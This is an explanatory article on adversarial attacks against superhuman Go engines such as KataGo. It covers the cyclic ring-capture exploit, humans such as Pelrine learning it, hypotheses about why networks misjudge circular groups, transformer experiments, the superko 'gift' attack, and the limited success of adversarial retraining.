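Until White's move 189, Black could have saved the ring and won the game by a huge margin with any of several straightforward moves. The expert thought someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. Black played elsewhere, and move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game went on for another 109 moves, but Black could not make up the loss.

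For most of such a game, KataGo's value network typically gives it more than a 99 per cent chance of winning, which shows that it is not taking a calculated risk. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that engines of this kind have trouble judging groups that form a closed loop, which are very rare in normal play.

The attack usually ends in a lopsided win or loss. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, shows ten games at 4,096 visits on its project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary won eight of them, seven by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. It gives away most of the board to set its trap, so it has almost nothing left if the trap fails. It also needs space, and on boards smaller than 12 by 12 it neither formed the ring nor won.

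### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

Games against humans place the adversary near the bottom of the scale, although the 97.3 per cent result alone would place it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go novice, played it twice without computer help and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then let the public play it for a month on the Go server KGS. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, that of a novice who has learned the basics. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a complete beginner to 1, followed by the dan ranks for stronger amateurs.

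This completes the loop that Wang and colleagues had been looking for, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novices, and the novices beat the adversary. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary because its search still predicted KataGo's moves when it played humans. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary's skill transferred poorly even to some other versions of KataGo.

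One of those versions, from an early stage of KataGo's training, is much weaker at Go, yet attacks that worked on the final network mostly failed against it. Wang and colleagues suspect that its cautious play protected it. When well ahead, it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to rescue the group under attack. The stronger network uses those moves to gain more points.

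### Other engines

An attack can also transfer, meaning it works on a system it was not developed on. Wang and colleagues tried the adversary, with no further training, on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two open-source engines with the same general design as KataGo. At the settings used, both engines beat KataGo at 128 visits in most games. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent).

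Thirteen wins are too few to give precise rates, but a player of novice strength would normally win none. The adversary was also at a disadvantage here, because its search again assumed that KataGo would be making the replies. The low win rates could mean that the other engines are less prone to the error, or that the adversary had learned to induce it in KataGo in particular and the others avoided it by chance.

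Wu had evidence for the second explanation. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread that RobertJasiek started, Wu wrote that in about 2020 or 2021 he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thought, MiniGo on ring-shaped groups, and that they all misjudged the positions in the same way. He expected the moves needed to reach such a position to differ between engines.

### People learn the attack

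Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Unlike the adversary, a human can adjust to an engine's habits during a game.

In his version, he first sets up a group and lets the engine surround it with a closed ring of stones. He then surrounds the ring from outside and has to make its capture certain before the engine starts to defend it. Meanwhile, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. The method requires a good deal of skill, because no two games follow the same moves.

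Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo bot that was the strongest bot available there and had no connection with the researchers. He then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones and won each time. The nine-stone game was harder to set up because the bot's extra stones surrounded his inner group from the start. By move 141 he had enclosed the ring, but so loosely that the bot could easily have saved its group or captured important stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the ring at about move 227. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move, a setting at which top professionals normally cannot beat either.

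Other players also won this way against several engines, including the Chinese program FineArt and the open-source program Sai. It is unclear how strong a player needs to be. One contributor to the forum thread said that a 5-kyu player, far below Pelrine's level, had reported succeeding on another server, but this is a second-hand account of a single attempt.

These wins are better evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's thirteen wins. They also show that the adversary had not merely memorised a few sequences that confused one network, because Pelrine learned an idea from its games and could apply it to engines and starting positions that the adversary had never trained on.

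### The newspaper account

The story reached the general public in February 2023. Waters (2023) reported in the Financial Times (reprinted as *Rumors of humanity's irrelevance may be premature*) that Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games without direct computer support, after software had played more than a million games against KataGo to find a blind spot. Both figures match the research paper.

The American Go Association's extract from the Financial Times report wrongly calls the flaw "previously unknown". The strategy for exploiting it was new, but Wu's tests show that he had known for at least a year that engines misjudged ring-shaped groups. Wang and colleagues did not know this when they trained their adversary, and they write that nobody knew the error could be turned into a reliable way of winning.

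The same extract describes the result as a reversal of the computer victory of 2016, but Lee Sedol lost that match to a different program, AlphaGo, in normal play. Pelrine's wins do not suggest that humans have caught up in normal play. The extract also attributes the weakness to most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, which Go games cannot show. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever* says that FAR AI's program produced a plan of attack that was "handed off to Pelrine". This understates his part, since he belonged to the team and worked out a usable method from the game records himself.

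### Is "superhuman" still the right word?

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, remarked in *David beats Go-liath* that superhuman intelligence is not always what people think it is, even in a limited domain. It seems odd to say that a program plays better than every human if it loses 14 games out of 15 to an amateur.

Competitive games do not normally discount a win because a computer helped the player prepare. Chess professionals prepare with engines, and a grandmaster who wins with an opening idea that a computer found still gets the full point. This weakens one defence of the word "superhuman", which is that Pelrine only exploited a weakness that a computer had found, at a cost that no individual player could afford. He had no assistance during the games, and he had to adapt the idea to positions that no computer had prepared for him.

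The score was so one-sided because only one side could learn. A professional who lost a ring of stones in this way would study the game and probably never fall for it again, but JBXKata005 kept losing the same way. Wang and colleagues make a related point about engine ratings on public servers, where people can play a bot repeatedly and adjust to it while the bot stays the same. The weakness still counts against the engine, because people normally use engines in this frozen form.

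Human champions presumably have weaknesses too, but nobody can play a million training games against a champion to find them. In the forum thread, RobertJasiek observed that human and AI understanding both have gaps, though possibly different ones. KataGo differs in how little Go an attacker needs to know. A program of 17-kyu strength could exploit the hole in KataGo's play, whereas a hole in a world champion's opening play would probably be useful only to another very strong player.

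Wang and colleagues still call KataGo superhuman. Gleave, McLean and colleagues explain that a system can surpass top professionals in the common case yet do worse than an amateur in certain situations. "Superhuman" is therefore accurate as a description of average-case performance, but misleading if it suggests that no human can win. The difference rarely matters to a professional who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. It would have mattered to anyone offering a prize for beating the 2022 version, because a strong amateur who had read Wang and colleagues' paper could have won it.

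## Why the engines misjudge circular groups, and why more search does not save them

Separate teams built KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, yet all three misjudge circular groups, so the cause is probably something the engines have in common. All three use the same kind of neural network, learn from self-play and choose moves by tree search. The most detailed explanation, from KataGo's creator David Wu, starts with the network.

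### Counting liberties around a ring

The engines use convolutional networks, which hold a set of numbers for every point on the board and recalculate them layer by layer. In each layer, the new numbers at a point depend mainly on the old ones at that point and its eight neighbours, so information takes many layers to cross the board. Wu compared this to a game of telephone when he set out his hypothesis in a 2023 online discussion of the attack.

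The safety of a large group can depend on liberties far from most of its stones. Wu suspects that the network learns to count these liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, it passes a count of four to its western neighbour. Another count travels from west to east, and the group's total is the sum of the two counts a stone receives and its own liberties. This works for groups shaped like a line or a branching tree, because each count stops growing once it includes every liberty up to the end of the group.

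Because a ring has no end, a count passed from stone to stone can go round again and include the same liberties more than once. In a hypothetical ring of 20 stones with five liberties, each touching only one stone, the count travelling clockwise reaches five after 20 layers. After 40 layers it has gone round twice and reached ten, as has the count travelling the other way. The total at every stone is then at least 20, which makes the group look very safe, but the opponent needs only five moves to fill the real liberties and may be close to capturing it.

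To avoid this, the network would have to track where each part of a count came from. Wu thinks this would be harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity, with very little benefit in ordinary games. He estimates that large rings that are not otherwise safe occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover them.

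Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident that this account was broadly right, meaning that convolutional networks and scarce data were the main reason for the error, even if he had some details wrong. RobertJasiek, who started the forum thread, objected that nobody had identified concepts such as living groups inside the network. Wu agreed that his hypothesis was "not proven", but he had indirect evidence for it.

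Much of this evidence came from positions that Wu edited by adding and removing liberties, filling in eyes, and making or breaking connections. He used the network's predictions of who would own each point to check which stones it predicted would survive. Across many positions, the large error appeared when a new connection closed a group into a ring, and it went away when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. Years earlier, he had also trained networks with too few layers to carry information across the whole board. In those networks, an eye affected the predictions for nearby stones, but the effect faded further along the same group. This fits a relay, though it concerns eyes and not liberties.

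Another participant in the 2023 discussion doubted that liberty counting could fully explain the errors, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems where a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supported his view, because KataGo handles interior liberties when there is no large ring but fails when there is one, whether the ring's liberties lie outside it or are shared with the group inside.

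KataGo's design raises a more serious difficulty for Wu's hypothesis. Wang and colleagues mention that hand-written code calculates liberty counts and supplies them to the network as an input, because engines sometimes overlooked that a very large group was about to be captured. A network that receives these counts should not have to work them out by relay. The hypothesis can still hold if the relayed quantity is something broader, such as the group's overall security. Wu's forum posts do describe the error as one about the life and death of groups, but nobody has yet identified the quantity.

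### What changes in the network when a ring closes

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers it calculates at each layer for a given position. They compared pairs of nearly identical positions, only one of which contained a closed ring. In one pair, taken from a game that a team member had played against KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point. It didn't affect any group's liberties, which groups were alive or which moves were best. Even so, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

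The clearest difference appeared at layer 26. Each of this layer's 256 channels has one number for every point on the board. In two or three channels, the numbers differed across the entire board, and no earlier layer showed anything comparable. The same channels stood out in an artificial position and, more faintly, in one where the ring was safe anyway. As a check, the researchers changed an irrelevant stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

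Wang and colleagues then compared different versions of the network on the same closed ring. The same layer-26 channels differed between the version they had attacked and the newest version, which had trained on ring positions. But the two versions already differed markedly by layers 21 and 22. They therefore caution that layer 26 may only be where an error from an earlier layer shows most strongly.

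These comparisons are good evidence that the network responds to the closing of the ring itself, but they don't show that it counts liberties twice. A channel that marks every large ring as safe could produce the same pattern. A stronger test would alter these channels and check whether the misjudgement disappears.

The error also shows in KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which typically stays above 99 per cent until just before the capture. Wang and colleagues scored these predictions with a standard penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. A player who claims a 99 per cent chance of winning and loses gets a penalty of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for claiming an even chance. In the games KataGo lost at 4,096 visits, its average penalty was well above the self-play level for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before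 the end. In one game, its estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss.

The adversary's own estimates were less extreme and changed more slowly. The adversary also uses a convolutional network, much smaller than KataGo's, so such a network can apparently learn to predict the outcome of these games if it trains on enough of them. But the adversary only had to learn whether KataGo would fall into the trap, which is easier than judging rings correctly against any opponent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary sometimes misjudges rings too.

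### Replacing the convolutional network

If convolution caused the weakness, an engine without it should be safe. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this with a vision transformer, a network that can combine information from any parts of the board within a single layer instead of passing it from neighbour to neighbour. Wu had said that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better and knew of nobody who had tried one in Go.

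The researchers kept KataGo's inputs and outputs but replaced the main body of its network with a transformer. The transformer divided the board into patches of two by two points, and its final version had 16 layers. They trained it through self-play, using only games their own transformers had played. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 chip, a small fraction of the computation used to train KataGo.

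The engine's estimated Elo rating was 3863 at 32,768 visits a move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, 3877, and 3974 at 65,536 visits. These figures are extrapolated from games against versions of KataGo, but results against people support them. The engine rose to ninth place on KGS, although top professionals rarely play there. *Vision transformer*, a page on FAR AI's project site, describes three games against professionals. The engine beat Yilun Yang, lost to Ryan Li and then won a rematch against Li.

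The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of its games against this one at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained it further against this engine, the adversary won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine, playing without computer help, also beat the transformer at this setting.

The adversary's extra training took 409 V100 days, nearly three quarters of the compute used to train the transformer, and the adversary had received far more training before that. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness exists in a transformer, but not that an attacker could find it there with little computation.

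For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a smaller convolutional engine in the same way. It was highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that attack did not depend on the transformer's design. Both engines became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, but the convolutional engine did so at a lower playing strength, which suggests transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength.

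The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, and at 512 visits it misjudged a ring that the researchers had set up on an 11×11 board. This is evidence against the explanation that its 16 layers are too few to assess a ring that spans much of the board, because it should then do better on small boards. The researchers accept that a much deeper transformer or another design might still solve the problem.

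The experiment shows that the weakness doesn't require convolution. It doesn't show that the network's design is irrelevant. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network of ten blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks, testing both on 24 of the cyclic adversary's games. A measure the paper calls the attack probability was 70.44 per cent for the convolutional network and 23.91 per cent for the mixed one, so the mixed design clearly helped but did not remove the weakness.

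Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because an engine that plays only against copies of itself may explore too little to reveal that its way of judging groups fails on circular ones. They also say the problem may lie in deep learning more generally.

The results of Ju and colleagues are a reason to doubt that self-play is the whole cause. Their two networks for the full-sized board learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, yet the convolutional one still did badly on rings. Large, weak rings are very rare in both human games and ordinary self-play. Wu hypothesised that convolution and scarce data both contribute to the weakness, and the transformer experiment is evidence against the first explanation but not the second. Wu also saw KataGo's judgement of many ring positions change dramatically within two months after such positions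 were added to a few tenths of a per cent of its training games.

Rarity can't fully explain the errors either, because people also seldom meet such rings. A beginner who meets one can still count its liberties one at a time and stop on returning to the first stone. The networks seem to need many examples before they treat rings correctly, and self-play doesn't supply that many. Self-play and network design may also make each other's effects worse. One participant in the 2023 discussion suggested that a network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, then lose to them in another and forget what it learned about the first.

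### What more search achieves

With unlimited search, an engine would play perfectly however bad its network was, but real engines have to stop much earlier. The cyclic adversary won 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and still won 82 per cent at one million visits and 72 per cent at ten million. Wang and colleagues ran 50 games at each of the two higher settings, which gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 69 to 91 and 58 to 84 per cent, so the difference between these two results could be chance. The fall from 97.3 per cent is too large to be chance, but reaching 72 per cent took about 2,400 times as much search.

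Some of this improvement came from the adversary's own limitations. Its assumption that KataGo replies without searching becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. In one set of 50 games at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position and then making a mistake. When the researchers had it simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions.

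More search might also lead KataGo to form fewer rings without making it better at judging them. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one. To test judgement directly, they took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and went back to the last position in each where it could still have won. At the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. More search improved its judgement of rings, and it chose a winning move in two positions at 5,000 visits, in five at 50,000 and in eight at 500,000.

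The fully trained adversary partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. The average was 6.4 for the earlier adversary, which played against KataGo with less search. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

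KataGo's wins are not clear evidence that it detected the danger. The team's Go expert reviewed ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but did not. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, but typically with moves that a player with a large lead might make anyway.

Search corrects the error slowly because it relies on the network that makes the error. If the value network rates the ring as safe in nearly all the positions where the search stops, looking further ahead mostly repeats the mistake. The search has to reach positions where the capture has happened or is obvious, and the policy network may give a low probability to the moves that lead there.

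A simplified form of the selection rule given earlier shows how long this can take. The search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

As before, Q is the move's average value and P its probability from the policy network. N and n count the visits to the position and to the move, and c is a constant. Suppose KataGo is considering a careless move to which the opponent has one refuting reply. The policy network gives this reply a probability of 0.00001, and its provisional value is 0.1 worse for the opponent than that of the reply the search prefers. Let c be 1. The search has not yet tried the refutation, so n is 0 and the second term is 0.00001 × √N. The preferred reply has received nearly all the visits, so its second term is close to zero. The search will try the refutation only when

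0.00001 × √N > 0.1

√N must therefore exceed 10,000, so the search first visits the refutation after about 100 million visits to the position. Because of the square root, a probability ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many visits. If the reply had a probability of 0.001, 10,000 visits would be enough.

A single visit to the refutation may not change much. If the value network also misjudges the position after the refutation, Q stays low and n is now 1, so the second visit comes only after about 400 million visits to the parent position, and the third after about 900 million. The search as a whole usually needs more visits than this, because the parent is only one position in the tree.

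This is an illustration. KataGo's actual search uses different constants and several further adjustments, and the probabilities in the games it lost may have been much higher than 0.00001. But Wang and colleagues found a position in which the capture came only three moves after the decisive mistake, and KataGo still chose the wrong move with one million visits, though it found the right one with 2.5 million.

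### Earlier blind spots

Go engines had trouble with simple tactics before anyone attacked them with circular groups. One such tactic is the ladder, often the first that a beginner learns. One player threatens to capture some stones, the other has only one way to escape, and each pair of moves repeats the situation one step further along a diagonal, sometimes for dozens of moves. The fleeing stones are lost if they reach the edge of the board or enemy stones, but they escape if they reach friendly stones, which is usually disastrous for the attacker.

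A person can follow a ladder in their head because each step offers almost no choice of moves. Engines can misjudge a ladder even with thousands of visits, especially when it starts early in the game. KataGo avoids the problem because separate, hand-written code works out the ladders and gives the network the result. Network design also affects how well an engine recognises ladders. In the experiments by Ju and colleagues, the mixed network recognised them with 80.01 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.15 per cent for the convolutional one.

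Another weakness is an extremely complicated corner opening called the flying dagger, in which a player must find several unusual moves to avoid falling behind. KataGo's developers added a large collection of flying dagger variations to its training games. The transformer engine trained without that collection, and in the game it lost to Li, it fell behind in this opening. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the rematch, which the engine won. Self-play had made the engine about as strong as a top professional but had not removed this weakness, which Go programmers already knew about.

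Engines can also fail at a simple plan that allows no mistakes. Wang and colleagues constructed a position in which Black wins by connecting a row of separate groups. Whenever White plays between two of them, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any pair. KataGo lost 40 per cent of its games as Black when it played itself from this position. The position is nothing like one from a real game, so this result does not show that an opponent could exploit the fault.

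The most famous failure came in March 2016, in the fourth game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. Lee's 78th move, a surprising wedge in the centre, turned a game that AlphaGo had seemed to be winning. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but that its estimate of its chances fell only at around move 87. When KataGo loses a circular group, its estimate likewise stays high after its position is no longer winning. But Lee was one of the world's best players, and the move he found in that one game did not give weaker players a way to beat AlphaGo repeatedly.

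The cyclic attack is more serious than these earlier failures because it wins consistently against top engines, even when they search a great deal, and doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. Programmers could write code for ladders because they knew that engines misjudged them and knew how to specify the correct answer. As Wang and colleagues point out, that approach cannot fix a weakness that nobody has noticed, or one whose correct rule is too hard to write down.

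## Attempts to repair the weakness

Once Go programmers knew about the cyclic attack, they could try to repair the weakness by adding ring-shaped groups to an engine's training games and letting the network learn from the results, without writing a rule for such groups. KataGo's developers began doing this in December 2022. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the retrained networks and tried a more intensive form of the same repair.

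They thought Go should be one of the easier places to make an AI system robust, because the engines are far stronger than people and an adversary can only make legal moves. People who understand the cyclic attack can also tell a novice how to stop it, so a superhuman program should be able to learn the defence.

### Three standards for a robust engine

Every engine would fail a test of zero exploitability. Tseng and colleagues therefore set three less demanding standards, which they call human robustness, training-compute robustness and inference-compute robustness.

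An engine is human-robust if it makes no game-losing blunder that a person would avoid. The precise definition involves an imaginary all-knowing observer who can have a person of ordinary skill choose some of the engine's moves, without knowing how the game will turn out. If the person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result than the engine, the engine is not human-robust. Because the observer picks the moment, the person does not have to guess where the engine will go wrong. The word "intentionally" rules out accidental protection. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can spoil an attack that needs those stones later, but they would lose this protection once they learned to play better.

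Training-compute robustness is the cost of producing an adversary that wins. For an engine π and a chosen level p, it is

R_p(π) = min over σ of the compute needed to train σ

where σ can be any adversary that beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games and uses no more computation per move than π does. The original cyclic adversary won 97 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, so it sets a limit at p = 0.03. Tseng and colleagues put its training cost at 10 per cent of KataGo's. Wang and colleagues had arrived at 14 per cent with a lower estimate of what KataGo's own training took. Either figure is only an upper limit on R, since someone may find a cheaper attack. The measure also assumes that the attacker can query the engine's network but cannot copy it. An attacker with the network file could win half the games at no training cost by playing the engine against itself.

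Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which an engine's results against an adversary improve as the engine searches more. A natural baseline is its rate of improvement against a copy of itself with fixed search. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the engine is poor at correcting the mistake the adversary exploits.

### Training on ring positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's play. When one side captured a ring that the value network had rated as safe, the result contradicted the network's estimate, and training adjusted the estimate. As players online found other arrangements of rings that the engine misjudged, the developers added those too, and the share of games started from such positions rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

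The original adversary stopped winning altogether, but it had been trained against an older network and not against the new one. Wang and colleagues trained it further against KataGo's network of May 2023, and it then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the newest attacks to the training games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary further against two later networks.

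| KataGo network | Visits per move | Cyclic adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 (no ring training) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 2023 to 2024, but this does not mean that ring training made KataGo worse. Each row from 2023 on uses an adversary trained against that network, and some of the training runs may have gone better than others.

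The last column counts all the computation used to produce an adversary, including the training of the earlier versions it started from. Someone who already had those versions would need far less. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 days of computing on one V100 chip, but 3,378 of those days went into the 2023 adversary. Adapting it to the new network took the remaining 293 days, about 0.7 per cent of the computation used to produce that network.

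The new attacks are variants of the old one. The adversary for the May 2024 network induces KataGo to form a larger, more oblong ring, and the one for the December 2023 network builds a different shape inside the ring. In both cases, a human in KataGo's place could capture the stones inside the ring before losing the ring, because those stones have few liberties and cannot escape. By the standard of human robustness, the retrained networks fail in the same way as the original.

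### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for an attack that did not use rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned to capture rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new adversary won 91 per cent of games against that network playing at 512 visits, and used 6 per cent as much training compute as KataGo. They estimate that the December 2023 network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

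The attack depends on superko, a rule that prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose White has one stone in a confined space next to a black group and adds a second stone beside it. Black captures both by playing a single stone. White could normally capture that stone in return, but this would recreate the position from before White added the second stone, so superko forbids it. White has to play elsewhere first, which gives Black a turn to secure the point as an eye. White has then lost two stones and may have brought a dead black group back to life.

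*Positional adversarial training*, a page on FAR AI's project site, describes a game in which KataGo, playing White against the adversary, estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm. At move 344 it did this again beside a large dead group, and three moves later that group had two eyes. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

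The mistake is hard to attribute to a gap in KataGo's knowledge of the rules, because it had trained with superko and its network's input includes the moves that superko forbids. The gift would gain nothing even without superko. A human would avoid the problem by not playing the second stone.

More search does protect KataGo against the gift attack. The adversary's win rate falls at high visit counts, and people find the attack hard to use when KataGo searches at all. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had learned the cyclic attack, won with the gift attack when KataGo did not look ahead. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the positions, but KataGo never made the gift. The gift attack is therefore a much weaker practical threat than the cyclic one. It matters because it came from the first serious attempt to look for an attack from a different starting point, against a network whose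 developers had spent a year repairing the known fault.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on ring positions teaches KataGo about attacks that someone has already found. A more ambitious approach is to keep finding new attacks and training against each one, in the hope that eventually none are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary.

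In each round, the defender trained first, playing 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. When the defender's win rate stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary against it until the adversary won most of its games at a chosen visit count or used up its training budget.

The 18 per cent share is many times larger than in KataGo's own training. The researchers were willing to give up some ordinary strength for robustness. They also had the defender play the adversary from the start of the game, which takes more games than starting from prepared positions but does not require anyone to know which positions matter. The self-play games were meant to preserve the defender's general skill, which networks can lose if their training data is too narrow. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page of specialised networks includes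 one fine-tuned only on 9×9 boards, with a warning that it will have forgotten how to evaluate other sizes accurately.

Every defender quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It could also still beat all the earlier adversaries, because its training data included games from previous rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100 per cent, even though the adversary played very poor Go. With almost no search, it remained vulnerable throughout.

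The adversaries usually recovered just as reliably. The ninth and last one won 59 per cent of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. Its training took 26 per cent as much compute as the defender's, counting in the defender's total the compute used to train the adversaries it had trained against. All nine adversaries used rings and differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. The last one tended to use a very small inner group. These variations make little difference to a human defender, but the network seems to have had to learn each one separately.

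The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did badly against the defenders they were trained to beat, but the ninth also beat all the earlier defenders, even when those defenders searched a great deal. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three adversaries had got stuck during training and that their opponents were no more robust than the final defender. If the experiment had stopped after one of those three rounds, the defence would have seemed to work.

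The defender's training also made it somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. With both engines at 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the final defender, a lead of about 115 Elo points. In theory, an engine could become robust without losing strength, because a perfect player would be both as strong and as robust as possible.

### An adversary from outside the sequence

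A real attacker would not have to continue from the ninth adversary, so Tseng and colleagues took the early version of the original adversary that had also produced the gift attack and trained it directly against the final defender. Although it had no access to the defenders from the first eight rounds, it rediscovered rings, this time long ones surrounded by many stones in atari (with only one liberty left). The defender could usually have captured some of these stones, but instead it filled the last liberty of its own group.

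This adversary used less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute and won 81 per cent of games when the defender used 512 visits. It trained faster than the original adversary, and its win rate at 256 visits passed 60 per cent after 500 V100 days. But it won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, and its progress had levelled off after 1,401 V100 days. The original adversary, by contrast, soon learned to win at high visit counts once it could beat the unrepaired KataGo at low ones.

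Another adversary, which started from the finished cyclic attack, showed the same pattern. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits with 9 per cent of the defender's compute, but failed at high visit counts. Only the ninth adversary, which had trained alongside the defender through every round, won regularly when the final defender searched deeply.

### What the defences achieved

These results may mean that the networks learn to counter particular attacks but not the general idea behind them. The final defender had played nearly a fifth of its training games against adversaries that captured rings, and it still misjudged rings with an unfamiliar group inside. The results may also mean that the repairs partly worked, because they made the attack harder to find and less reliable. Good evidence supports both interpretations, and the effect of search helps to distinguish between them.

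When the May 2024 network went from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, its score against the cyclic adversary rose from 25 to 44 per cent, a gain of about 150 Elo points by the formula given earlier. That is about 37 points for each of the four doublings of search. The same calculation gives about 70 points per doubling for the December 2023 network against its cyclic adversary, and 30 for the final defender against the ninth adversary. According to KataGo's training site, doubling the engine's speed may be worth 150 to 250 points in games between KataGo networks. The comparison is rough, because that estimate comes from games with well under 1,000 visits a move and the benefit probably shrinks at higher settings, but search was still doing unusually little to correct the error.

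The final defender gained about 800 points against the adversary from outside the sequence as its search doubled three times, from 512 to 4,096 visits. Here search corrected the error at least as fast as it improves ordinary play. The network was still easy to fool, but the engine was reasonably safe as long as it had time to search. Tseng and colleagues similarly found that search helps the defended engines recover well against this adversary and the gift attack, but not against their strongest opponents.

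Pelrine's attempts suggest that the repairs also made KataGo harder for humans to attack. He had beaten the older KataGo at 100,000 visits. Against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, he needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the attack that its own adversary had learned. According to *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo kept detecting the danger in time. He finally won by making his last preparatory move also capture part of KataGo's group, so that it looked like an ordinary, profitable move. The version with the larger ring was easier, and he used it to beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

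The computation figures are less encouraging for the defenders. The adversary for the May 2024 network needed more computation in total than the original one, but KataGo's training computation had grown even faster, so the attack's computation fell from 10 to 9 per cent of that used for training. The newer adversary also won less often, so a successful attack did become harder, though mostly in the sense that the same amount of computation now produces a lower win rate.

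In each round of the nine-round experiment, attacking used 18 times as much compute as defending, and Tseng and colleagues find that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. They still think the overall balance favours attackers, because an attacker needs only one variation that works and the defender has to withstand all of them. Whether attackers keep this advantage depends on how many variations there are. If the number is limited, a defender that trained on enough attacks might eventually leave attackers with no new ones, but nine rounds were not enough to tell.

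Since finding attacks is the bottleneck, the most direct improvement would be a more efficient way to find many different ones. The researchers also suggest training against a population of strategies, and updating the engine while the attacker is learning instead of leaving it fixed.

### Changing the network as well as the games

Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer did not remove the weakness, but Ju and colleagues reduced it with ResTNet, a network that combines the two designs. They developed it because they regard circular groups and ladders as long-range patterns that AlphaZero's usual design cannot handle. Unlike the nine rounds of adversarial training, ResTNet made the engine both more robust and stronger in normal play. On the full-sized board, its win rate against a set of four KataGo networks was 60.9 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for the purely convolutional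 version.

However, the evidence that ResTNet is more robust comes from games that the original cyclic adversary had already played. KataGo's retrained networks did even better against that adversary, never losing to it, but they lost to its successors. The comparison is not entirely fair to ResTNet, which improved without special training on rings and so may have learned something more general. Training an adversary against ResTNet itself would test this.

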